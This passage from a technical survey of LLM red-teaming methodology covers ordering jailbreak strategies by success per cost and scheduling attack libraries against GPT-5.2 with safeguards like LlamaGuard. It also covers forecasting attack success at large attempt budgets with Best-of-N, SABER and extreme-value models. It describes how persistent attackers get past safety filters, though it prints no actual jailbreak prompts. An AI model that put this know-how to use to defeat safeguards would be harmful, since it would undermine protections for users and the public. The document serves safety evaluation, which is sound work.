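| 150 promising and 150 unpromising | 1.3 and 5.3 | 12 breaches |

Both choices give the right total on average. With equal chances, the team would need to continue about 460 conversations to match the precision of the second row, so favouring the promising ones saves about a third of the work. If the team misjudges which conversations are promising, the estimate is less precise, but the weights keep it correct on average. Continuing only the promising conversations could bias the estimate, because weights cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of selection.

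*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) extends this line of work to tasks that arrive one after another. Its method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent needs for each task, and updates its predictions as results come in. Some runs end before anyone knows whether the bound was right. Counting all of these runs as errors makes later bounds too high, and ignoring them makes later bounds too low.

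PROBE uses weights to correct for the missing results, and fills the gaps with a model's guess in a way that cancels out on average. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a bound is too low, and the evaluator tests the task with probability one half. An untested task enters the calculation as an error of 0.2. A tested task enters as 1.8 if the bound was too low and as −0.2 if it wasn't. If the true chance of an error is 5% instead of 20%, the average is

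½ × 0.2 + ½ × (0.05 × 1.8 − 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.05

A bad guess does not change the average, but a good one reduces the random variation, so the method can give tighter bounds for the same budget.

Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repair, medical document retrieval and instruction following, with a target of 90% coverage. On repair and retrieval, the uncorrected predictions were too low more than 10% of the time, and a baseline that used weights alone gave needlessly high bounds. PROBE came closer to 90% with tighter bounds than the baseline. The researchers suggest applying the framework to unsafe behaviour, but their experiments measured only how long agents took to succeed at ordinary tasks. An upper bound is also harder to obtain for breaches, since an attacker may never reach some goals.

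## The order in which attack strategies are tried

Once testers have decided how many attempts each goal gets, they have to choose the order in which to try attack strategies. If every strategy is tried and no attempt affects another, the final success rate is the same in any order. But the order affects how early breaches occur, which changes the curve of success against effort and the average effort an attack takes.

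Suppose a red teamer has three strategies for a goal and will try each at most once, stopping at the first breach. The strategies are independent, so the failure of one doesn't change the others' chances of success.

| Strategy | Chance of a breach | Cost | Chance divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 |

All three strategies fail with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, so the chance of a breach is 64% in any order, but the expected cost depends on the order. In the order B, A, C, the red teamer always spends 1 on B, spends 10 on A in the 80% of cases where B fails, and spends 4 on C in the 40% of cases where both fail. The expected cost is therefore 1 + 8 + 1.6 = 10.6.

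| Order | Breached at cost 5 | At cost 10 | At cost 11 | At cost 15 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 20% | 20% | 60% | 64% | 10.6 |
| B, C, A | 28% | 28% | 28% | 64% | 11.4 |
| A, B, C | 0% | 50% | 60% | 64% | 12.1 |
| C, B, A | 28% | 28% | 28% | 64% | 12.1 |
| A, C, B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 64% | 12.45 |
| C, A, B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 64% | 13.45 |

Trying the strategies in descending order of chance of success divided by cost gives the lowest cost. Ranking them by chance of success alone gives a cost of 12.1, and reversing the lowest-cost order gives the highest, 13.45. Switching from the lowest-cost order to its reverse would therefore raise cost per breach, the measure used in *TRACE*, from 16.6 to 21.0 with no change in the system or the strategies.

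The order with the lowest expected cost doesn't have the highest success rate at every budget. An adversary with exactly 10 to spend should start with A, which gives a 50% chance of a breach, because after paying for B there isn't enough left for A. If effort is measured in attempts, every strategy takes the same effort, so trying the strategies most likely to succeed first gives both the lowest expected effort and the highest success rate at every budget. The best first strategy therefore depends on the unit of effort: A for attempts, and B for money if the aim is to minimize expected cost.

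### The ranking rule and its proof

Engineers and doctors face the same ordering problem when they run tests one at a time until they know what is wrong. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews two decades of research on it. If the tests are independent and one positive result settles the question, the cheapest plan is to run them in descending order of the chance of a positive result divided by the cost of the test.

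The proof compares two orders that differ only in a pair of neighbours, as Geiger and Barnett do in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*. Let R be the chance that the red teamer gets as far as strategies i and j without a breach. Trying i first adds R × (c_i + (1 − p_i) × c_j) to the expected cost, where p is a strategy's chance and c its cost. Trying j first adds R × (c_j + (1 − p_j) × c_i). The difference is

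cost with i first − cost with j first = R × (p_j × c_i − p_i × c_j)

When p_i / c_i is greater than p_j / c_j, this is negative, so i should come first. The swap affects nothing else, because earlier strategies have already failed by then and later ones are needed only if both i and j fail, which is equally likely in either order.

Any order that departs from the ranking has at least one adjacent pair of strategies in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the expected effort. Repeating such swaps leads to the ranked order, so no other order can have a lower expected effort. In the example, swapping A and B at the start reduces the expected effort by 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, from 12.1 to 10.6.

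### Where the rule fails

Real strategies often fail together, because a safeguard that blocks one fictional scenario will probably block others. Suppose that strategy D breaches 50 of 100 goals, E breaches 45 of the same 50, and F breaches 20 of the rest, each using one attempt per goal. Trying them in order of success rate (D, E, F) takes an average of 2.0 attempts per goal, and E never adds a breach. Trying F before E reduces the average to 1.8.

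A natural fix is to choose whichever strategy breaches the most remaining goals for the effort it takes. Even this can miss the best order. Suppose one strategy breaches six of 12 goals, a second breaches the other six, and a third breaches four of the first six and three of the second. Starting with the third, which breaches the most goals, takes 19 attempts to breach all 12, while using only the first two takes 18. *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (Happach, Hellerstein and Lidbetter, 2020) proves that this way of choosing never takes more than four times the minimum effort. According to *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), no efficient method can guarantee a smaller factor for the basic version of the problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

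The simple ranking still holds under one kind of dependence. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives the same rule for a machine in which exactly one component is faulty. The equivalent for red teaming would be a set of goals where exactly one strategy works for each goal.

Attackers who learn from refusals can do better than any fixed order if some failures are more informative than others, because the best next step then depends on which kind of failure occurred. Adapting doesn't help when strategies are independent, since the attacker only reaches the second strategy if the first has failed. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) presents an attack that uses detailed scores from a judge to decide whether to refine a failed prompt or switch strategy. The attack outperformed existing automated attacks, particularly when the number of calls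 to the target was tightly limited.

Some strategies are worth trying only because they prepare later ones. Geiger and Barnett use the example of digging for treasure, where a digger has to remove the top layer of soil before reaching the next. Suppose a preparatory step takes 3 units of effort and can't produce a breach itself, but allows a second step that takes 1 unit and has a 60% chance of success. Ranked separately, the preparatory step comes last. Together, the two steps take 4 units for a 60% chance, or 0.15 per unit, so they should come before an unrelated strategy that takes 1 unit and has a 10% chance. Trying the pair first gives an expected effort of 4.4 units, compared with 4.6 for the reverse order.

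Account suspensions can make the final success rate depend on the order. If failing with strategy A leads to a permanent suspension half the time, and failing with B or C never does, trying A first gives a 57% chance of a breach, while trying it last gives the full 64%.

### Scheduling 30 attacks within five attempts

All these calculations assume that the attacker knows each strategy's chance of success. In practice the attacker has to estimate it from results on earlier goals, which may be misleading. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes an attacker who tries every known jailbreak on a few goals and then uses only the best one. The paper searched for an unlucky order of trial goals and found one that led this attacker to choose a jailbreak with a 5.1% success rate on later goals. With the same order, a method that kept updating its estimates reached 67.2%.

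*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways to order a fixed library of 30 published attacks, with budgets of one, three and five attempts per goal. The researchers first measured each attack's success rate on 50 harmful requests, then tested four schedulers on 100 different ones:

- **Fixed ranking** tries the attacks in order of their past success rates.
- **Semantic guidance** has a language model, GPT-4o, reorder the attacks for each goal, using descriptions of the attacks and the target as well as past success rates.
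- **Online feedback** updates the success rates after each goal, using a method called Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible success rate for each attack at random and tries the attacks from the highest draw to the lowest. Attacks with little data have widely varying draws, so they sometimes get a chance near the top.
- **The combined scheduler** starts from the language model's ranking and adjusts it after each goal.

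Each scheduler sets the order of strategies before starting on a goal, so the two that learn do so only between goals. The researchers tested three models without added safeguards and GPT-5.2 with three different safeguards. Backtranslation tries to infer the underlying request from the model's reply, SmoothLLM sends the model slightly altered copies of the prompt and compares its replies, and LlamaGuard is a classifier. Each cell shows ASR@1 followed by ASR@5, in per cent.

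| Target | Fixed ranking | Semantic guidance | Online feedback | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 50 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43 / 78 | 44 / 80 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25 / 62 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26 / 55 | 28 / 55 |
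| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5 / 25 | 14 / 35 |

On the three models without added safeguards, the fixed ranking was hard to improve on. Differences of two or three points are differences of two or three goals. Online feedback alone did worse than the fixed ranking on the first attempt against DeepSeek and Gemma, where its random draws replaced attacks that already worked well.

Safeguards made the old ranking unreliable. With LlamaGuard in place, the top-ranked attack fell out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. The fixed ranking reached a 19% success rate after three attempts and was still at 19% after five. The combined scheduler reached 35% with the same library and budget, so a tester who saw only the fixed ranking's curve might wrongly conclude that attack success had levelled off.

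Removing the past success rates reduced the fixed ranking to a random order, and ASR@5 on GPT-5.2 without safeguards fell from 77% to 19%. LlamaGuard caused an equally large drop under the fixed ranking. With online feedback, ASR@5 reached 64% even without the past success rates.

The random-order figures probably come from a single order. Against DeepSeek, attacks tried in random order breached 15% of goals on the first attempt and 72% within three. If these figures were averages over many random orders, every position would have the same 15% success rate, so three attempts could breach at most 45%. A single order with a strong attack in second or third place would explain the jump.

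#### What the scheduler itself costs

On GPT-5.2, the combined scheduler reduced the average number of attempts per goal from 2.60 to 2.40 compared with the fixed ranking, and the tokens used by the attacks from 3,535 to 2,446. But GPT-4o used another 11,885 tokens per goal to choose the order, so total token use was about four times that of the fixed ranking.

About 90% of the tokens that GPT-4o read were cached, and providers usually charge less for those. Even if cached tokens were free, the scheduler would still have used at least 1,220 uncached tokens to save 1,089 attack tokens. The trade-off was better with LlamaGuard, because attacks used more tokens and the combined scheduler saved about 2,600 of them. Online feedback alone needed no language model. On GPT-5.2 without safeguards, it used 2,426 attack tokens per goal and had an ASR@5 only two points lower.

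An adversary who fears suspension may still prefer the combined scheduler, because it makes the fewest attempts.

None of the four schedulers accounts for how many tokens each attack uses. On DeepSeek, online feedback needed slightly more attempts per goal than the fixed ranking (1.22 against 1.14) but 40% fewer tokens, so it must have chosen attacks that use fewer tokens. Ranking attacks by their chance of success divided by the tokens they use might have saved more.

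The schedulers that learn also depend on the order of the goals. Over five goal orders, ASR@5 varied by 2 to 8 points with online feedback alone and by at most 2 with the combined scheduler. The researchers credit semantic guidance for this stability. Another likely reason is that the combined scheduler gives feedback little weight. An attack gains or loses one point for each place in the language model's ranking, and the adjustment for feedback is

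log((1 + successes) / (1 + failures))

With natural logarithms, an attack that has failed ten times and never succeeded loses 2.4 points, which is less than three places out of 30.

### Attackers who change between tests

If an attacker learns, the order in which testers test the systems also matters. An attacker that has practised on System A may do better against System B simply because B came second. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform on which automated attackers and safeguards compete for 30 rounds at a time. Because the platform can give an attacker hints based on all its past contests, *ACEA* resets the attacker's memory before each pairing of a safeguard and a target model, so that the attacker can learn only within that pairing's 30 rounds.

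Even with the reset, comparisons between GPT-4o and the other targets are not fair, because the researchers tested GPT-4o with the attacker in a different state. The weakest safeguard let through 13% of attacks on GPT-4o and 70% on a small Mistral model, but part of that gap may come from the difference in the attacker's state.

The 13% is an average of three runs with success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every round had an independent 13% chance of success, a run of 30 rounds would have no successes only about 1.4% of the time. Success in one round therefore probably affected later ones, as expected of an attacker that learns. Thirty such rounds provide less information than 30 independent attempts, so an evaluator needs several complete runs to measure the uncertainty.

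A reset attacker represents an adversary who is new to the system. To study experienced adversaries, an evaluator could let attackers keep their memory but start half of them on System A and half on System B. Medical researchers use the same design when each patient receives two treatments in turn.

Learning can also narrow what an attacker tries. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacking model and a smaller defending model against each other in three runs of 12 rounds, rewarding the attacker only for success. To measure variety, Tava converted the attacks on each goal into numerical representations of their meaning and calculated the average distance between them. By the end of training, the attackers had 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's variety.

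Over the same period, first-attempt success against the original defender rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 14% of successful attacks in the attacker's first three updates and 63% in its last three.

In two of the runs, variety rose by as much as 66% before it narrowed. The narrowing also coincided with attacks growing longer, and longer attacks tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the remaining variety was 68% to 72%. Tava ended the experiment after seeing the measure fall below the chosen threshold, so the stated confidence intervals are too optimistic.

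As an attacker narrows its range of strategies, its later attempts increasingly repeat earlier ones. If it has settled on one kind of attack and that kind fails for a particular goal, another hundred attempts may barely raise the chance of success. The time-to-breach curve then flattens, even though a different strategy might work immediately. Testers can look for this by recording the strategy used in each attempt.

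In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) present an adaptive tester that returns to kinds of risk where it has already found failures, but must change features such as the role, language or format each time. They warn that the tester's failure rate describes what it discovered and should not be taken as how often the system fails in use. If a system fails 40% of tests in one category and 5% in another, dividing the tests evenly gives a failure rate of 22.5%, while a tester that devotes 80% of its attempts to the first category will report 33%.

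### Conventions for reporting order

Testers who plot attack success against effort should state how they chose the order of strategies. This is especially important when the horizontal axis counts strategies, as in *Helpful to a Fault*, because each point then depends on which strategy they tried next.

| Convention | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | Does this version resist the same test better than the last one did? | The order may suit one version better than the other |
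| Average over random orders | How much effort would an adversary need who has the strategies but doesn't know which work? | Includes orders that an informed adversary would never use |
| Best order for the attacker | How little effort would a well-informed adversary need? | The best order is unknown and easy to overfit |

In the example with strategies A, B and C, an attacker with a budget of 11 has a 60% chance of a breach if they try the strategies in the best order, and a 39% chance on average over all six orders.

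Like a fixed set of attacks, a fixed order can exaggerate the benefit of a new safeguard. Backtranslation cut ASR@1 on GPT-5.2 from 36% to 12% under the fixed ranking, but only from 44% to 39% under the combined scheduler, which could adapt. A developer who wants to claim that a safeguard holds against capable adversaries should therefore report results for the best order testers can find.

Testers have to find the best order on one set of goals and measure it on another, as the scheduling study did with its 50 requests. Otherwise luck inflates the measured success rate. If 30 strategies all have a true success rate of 10% and are tested on a sample of 100 goals, the best one will typically succeed on about 16% of them.

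The average over random orders requires no extra attempts if testers have already tried every strategy once on every goal. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) uses such a record of 16 strategies to calculate what random ordering would achieve within ten attempts, as a baseline for a learned order. If m of n strategies work on a goal, the chance that a random order includes at least one of them in the first k attempts is

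1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k strategies from n. With 16 strategies and ten attempts, this is 62.5% for a goal on which one strategy works and 87.5% for a goal on which two do. Averaging over all goals gives one point on the curve, and repeating the calculation for each k gives the rest.

For 30 strategies and 100 goals, the full record takes 3,000 attempts, while a test that allows five attempts per goal takes at most 500. But testers can use the full record to calculate the curve for any fixed order, including orders nobody had thought of when the test was run. *TempQ-Jail* (2026), which studies attacks on video generators, likewise evaluates an order at every budget up to a maximum, so an order scores well only if it puts the successful prompts early.

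## Predicting attack success at budgets that were not tested

Testers can measure attack success only up to the number of attempts they make. An adversary with an automated attack may make 10,000 attempts at a goal, and testing 200 goals that thoroughly would mean judging up to two million replies. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict the later part of the time-to-breach curve from its beginning.

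### A straight line on logarithmic scales

Much of this work builds on an observation by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent each of 159 HarmBench requests to a model repeatedly, with small random changes, until a judge flagged a reply or they reached the limit of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. People then reviewed the flagged replies. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the text attack succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

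Across models, the results roughly followed

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(−log ASR@N) = log a − b × log N, which is a straight line against log N. For the line through the two Sonnet results, b is about 0.28 and the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is about 62%.

Hughes and colleagues tested the line as a forecast by fitting it to 1,000 attempts per goal and comparing its prediction with the final success rate. The average error was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final success rate.

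Part of that shortfall may arise because the researchers estimated the early part of the curve by shuffling the attempts within each run, even though each run had stopped at its first breach. A goal that took 900 attempts to breach therefore had a 1 in 900 chance of counting as breached on the first attempt. This inflates the estimate for early attempts, as averaging success rates from such runs also does, so the curve starts too high and appears to rise more slowly than it really does.

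On Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the curve levelled off at large budgets. Hughes and colleagues attribute this distortion to goals on which the attack had stopped at a reply that was flagged as harmful but that people later judged harmless.

### Why a spread of difficulty produces a power law

If each attempt on a goal has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This falls exponentially for a single goal, but the average over many goals falls much more slowly. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the goals. The average is then 1/(N + 1), so making ten times as many attempts leaves about a tenth as many goals unbreached. For example, 10% of goals remain unbreached after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999.

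The goals not yet achieved after N attempts are mostly those with a chance of success below about 1/N per attempt. How quickly the curve rises at large budgets therefore depends on how many goals have very small chances.

A Beta distribution is a flexible way to describe such a spread. It has two parameters, and the density of goals at chance p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

If α is below 1, goals pile up near zero. The smaller α is, the more of them there are with almost no chance of a breach. To find the share of goals that survive N attempts, multiply the density by (1 − p)^N and add up over all values of p. The multiplication only changes β to β + N, so the answer is

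1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density add up to 1. The ratio is also a product of N factors:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor is the chance of surviving one more attempt, so the pooled hazard at attempt t is α/(α + β + t − 1), which falls as the easier goals drop out. For large t it is close to α/t. Summing α/t over N attempts gives roughly α ln N, so the pooled survival curve, a mixture of exponential curves, is roughly proportional to e^(−α ln N) = N^(−α), which is a power law.

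The table compares a Beta mixture (α = 0.4, β = 4) to a list on which every goal has the same chance of success. The average chance per attempt is 9.1% in both.

| Attempts per goal | ASR if all goals have the same chance | ASR for the Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

From 100 attempts on, each tenfold increase multiplies the share of unbreached goals by about 0.4, which is 10^(−0.4).

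When success is high, the line that Hughes and colleagues found is nearly the same law, because −ln(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR. At an ASR of 90%, the two values are 0.105 and 0.100. At 10%, they are 2.3 and 0.9, so the laws differ at small budgets, where success is low.

### SABER: from 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta mixture into a forecasting method called SABER. The evaluator makes n attempts at every goal, without stopping at the first breach, and counts the breaches k for each goal. If the chances follow a Beta distribution, the probability of k breaches is

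P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

The evaluator fits a beta-binomial model by choosing the α and β that maximize the product of these probabilities over all goals. This is more reliable than fitting a Beta distribution to the goals' measured success rates, because a rate from a few attempts is mostly noise. For example, a goal with a 5% chance of a breach per attempt shows no breaches in ten attempts 60% of the time.

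The forecast itself starts from the measured success rate at n attempts and needs only α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose testers breach 60% of goals within 100 attempts and the fit gives α = 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, the unbreached share should fall from 40% to 40% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 16%, so the forecast ASR@1,000 is about 84%. With α = 0.2, the forecast would be about 75%.

A larger α therefore means faster growth. One sentence in the paper mistakenly associates a small α with rapidly growing risk, which contradicts the paper's own formula.

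Solving the same formula for N gives the budget needed to reach a target. In the example, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts per goal. This budget is much more sensitive to α than the forecast success rate is. If α could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, the forecast for 1,000 attempts ranges only from 82% to 86%, but the budget for 95% ranges from about 10,000 to 38,000. Feng and colleagues tested such budget estimates in three cases and found errors of 4% to 19%. However, those tests extrapolated only a short way, since the fits used 200 attempts and the measured budgets were 223, 320 and 484.

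#### Accuracy

The main experiment tested three attacks on two target models, with two judges and the same number of HarmBench goals as *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. SABER used 100 attempts per goal to predict ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method. The table shows four of the 12 combinations, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the target. ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 are language models trained to write attacks.

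| Attack | Judge | Naive forecast | SABER forecast | Measured ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variations | HarmBench classifier | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Random variations | General language model | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| ADV-LLM | HarmBench classifier | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | HarmBench classifier | 97.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The naive method takes each goal's measured success rate per attempt, r, and calculates the chance of at least one breach in N attempts as 1 − (1 − r)^N. A goal with no breaches in 100 attempts has a predicted chance of zero at any budget, while a single breach makes r 1% and the predicted chance within 1,000 attempts almost 100%. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore practically the same as the share of goals breached within 100. Its average error of 12 points is the amount by which that share grew between the two budgets.

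SABER's average error is small partly because the measured rate was above 98% in five of the 12 combinations, which left little room for a forecast to be wrong. The average error over the other seven was 2.3 points. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact, so the curves tended to rise faster than the fitted power law.

Once each goal has about 50 attempts, adding goals improves the estimate of α more than adding attempts. In a simulation with 159 goals, fits from 50 attempts per goal were almost as precise as fits from 1,000. The variance, however, kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of goals. In the real data, using only 80 goals raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9.

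The paper's confidence interval for the forecast accounts only for uncertainty in α and treats the measured ASR@n as exact. If the 159 goals are a random sample from a wider population, an ASR@100 of 60% has a standard error of about four points. The forecasting formula reduces this error to about 1.5 points at 1,000 attempts, but a report that generalises beyond the tested goals should still include it.

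### Rankings that reverse as the budget grows

ADV-LLM breached more goals than random variations did on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, according to the HarmBench classifier. By 15 attempts, the random variations had breached more, and at 1,000 attempts they had breached 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

This can happen under the Beta mixture because first-attempt success is the average chance, α/(α + β), while growth at large budgets depends on α alone. The forecasts in the table imply an α of about 0.33 for random variations and 0.15 for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM evidently worked well on some goals and hardly at all on many others. A developer who ranked attacks by ASR@1 would have prepared for ADV-LLM, even though random variations matter more against a persistent adversary.

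The ranking of two systems can reverse as the budget grows, for the same reason. Suppose every goal has a 5% chance of being breached per attempt on System C, while on System D half the goals have a 20% chance and half have a 0.1% chance. System D looks weaker on the first attempt, when attacks succeed about 10% of the time against 5% on System C. After 100 attempts per goal, the adversary has breached over 99% of goals on System C but only 55% on System D. Biroli derives the general result that, for the same typical difficulty, a wider spread of difficulty across goals makes a model weaker at small budgets and stronger at large ones.

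### When one Beta curve does not fit

A Beta distribution with α above zero implies that an adversary with enough attempts will eventually breach every goal. Some goals may really be out of reach for a given attack, for example because a filter blocks the request every time. Feng and colleagues give an extension for this case, in which a share π of goals has a chance of exactly zero:

ASR@N = (1 − π) × (1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β))

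Statisticians call such a fit zero-inflated. Its predicted success rate levels off at 1 − π. If 30% of goals in the earlier example are unbreachable (π = 0.3), success cannot exceed 70% at any budget, whereas the ordinary forecast for 1,000 attempts was 84%.

A short test provides little evidence about π. If each attempt at a goal has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, which leaves the same record as an unbreachable goal. Yet an adversary who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

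Even the zero-inflated version can fail. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals on three defended models. Attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some goals, but only rarely for a long tail of others. A zero-inflated Beta fit put the success rates at 100 attempts at 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%, while the measured rates were 67.0%, 22.0% and 15.0%. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were also below the rates measured at 100. The researchers drew no conclusion about larger budgets. Their fitting method was simpler than SABER's. Anchoring the forecast to the measured rate would have kept it from falling below that rate, but would not have corrected the assumed shape of the distribution.

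#### An exponent that drifts

Biroli argues that a power law is the wrong shape even when every goal can be breached. In his data, the chances of breaching each goal are approximately log-normal, so very small chances are much rarer than a Beta distribution implies.

Suppose the typical chance is 5% and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.8 in natural logarithms, close to what Biroli estimated for two of his models. Half the goals then have a chance below 5%, 10% of goals are below 0.5%, about 0.5% of goals are below 0.05%, and only 0.006% of goals are below 0.005%. Each tenfold decrease in the chance reduces the share of goals by a larger factor, about 5, then 19, then 85. In the lower tail of a Beta distribution with α = 0.4, each tenfold decrease would reduce the share by a factor of 2.5.

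On a log-log plot, the share of unbreached goals therefore bends downwards. On one small Qwen model, the local exponent (the equivalent of α at a given budget) rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. When the exponent rises, a forecast that keeps it fixed will predict too little success, as most of SABER's forecasts did.

Biroli fitted both shapes to results from up to 100 random variations per goal, using 400 goals and two Qwen models, then predicted the share of goals still unbreached after up to 10,000 variations. The log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta predictions were off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. The log-normal shape also did better with a stricter judge and when fitted to half the goals and used to predict the other half.

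This provides good evidence about the shape of the curve but little about whether prediction saves effort. Biroli drew 300 replies to each of the 100 variations, so the fit used 30,000 replies per goal to predict the outcome of 10,000. SABER's test was closer to the problem an evaluator faces.

### Polynomial or exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a general condition for how failure falls at large budgets. It depends on the safest goals. If some goals are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the failure rate falls polynomially, as a power of the number of attempts. If even the safest goal keeps some minimum chance of a breach, failure eventually falls exponentially. Their formula for k attempts covers both cases:

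1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The exponent ν plays the same role as α in the Beta mixture, and C is a constant. Here μ = −ln(1 − m), where m is the chance of a breach on the safest goals. If m is zero, μ is also zero and only the power law remains.

A small minimum chance barely shows in a short test. With m at 0.1%, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. The next table shows how much the forecast depends on assumptions about the hardest goals. All three rows start from 60% success at 100 attempts and use an exponent of 0.4.

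| Assumption about the hardest goals | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | ASR@100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances go all the way down to zero | 84% | 94% | 97% |
| 30% of goals are unbreachable | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| No goal has a chance below 0.1% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In experiments, Halder and colleagues found that the regime depended on the strength of the attack relative to the model. Success grew polynomially when they added no attack text to the requests. When they added optimised text, the curve for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model bent away from the straight line, as expected from the exponential factor. The curve for a stronger GPT model stayed roughly straight even under attack. They conclude that a strong attack on a weak model can leave no request safe.

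Biroli offers another explanation for such a bend. Any finite list has a hardest goal. Once the adversary has almost certainly breached all the others, the remaining failure rate is that goal's own, divided by the number of goals:

failure ≈ (1 − p_hardest)^N / (number of goals)

This always falls exponentially, whatever the wider population of goals looks like. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of his 400 goals, the bend came later for larger subsets, as expected if the length of the list caused the bend. He didn't reanalyse the data of Halder and colleagues, so both explanations may be partly right. An evaluator can check whether the length of the list matters by adding goals and seeing whether the bend moves.

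For most purposes the disagreement matters little in practice, because by the time the hardest goal dominates, the expected number of unbreached goals is below one. It does matter if a developer wants to claim that safeguards will keep blocking a few especially dangerous requests even at very large attack budgets.

A judge's false positives can also create an exponential regime if they occur on every goal, because each goal then has a minimum chance of being flagged on each attempt. On Biroli's smaller Qwen model, the bend appeared between 100 and 1,000 attempts with a lenient judge, but most of that judge's flags were false. With a stricter judge, the bend had not appeared by 10,000 attempts.

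### Forecasting the most vulnerable prompt

The forecasts described so far concern repeated attempts at the same goals, and their accuracy depends on the goals that are hardest to breach. A provider that will receive millions of different prompts is concerned instead with how bad the worst prompt will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

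They start by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line in the upper tail:

log(share of prompts with a score above s) = a × s + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n prompts, the highest score should be roughly the score that only 1 in n prompts exceeds, so they set the share of prompts scoring above s to 1/n and solve for s.

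In practice, if p is a prompt's chance of success, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 in 100 have at least a 0.01% chance of success and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least a 0.1% chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and 1.69 for 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 0.6% and 2%.

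Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four Claude models from 2024 or earlier, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes much less compute than sampling many replies.

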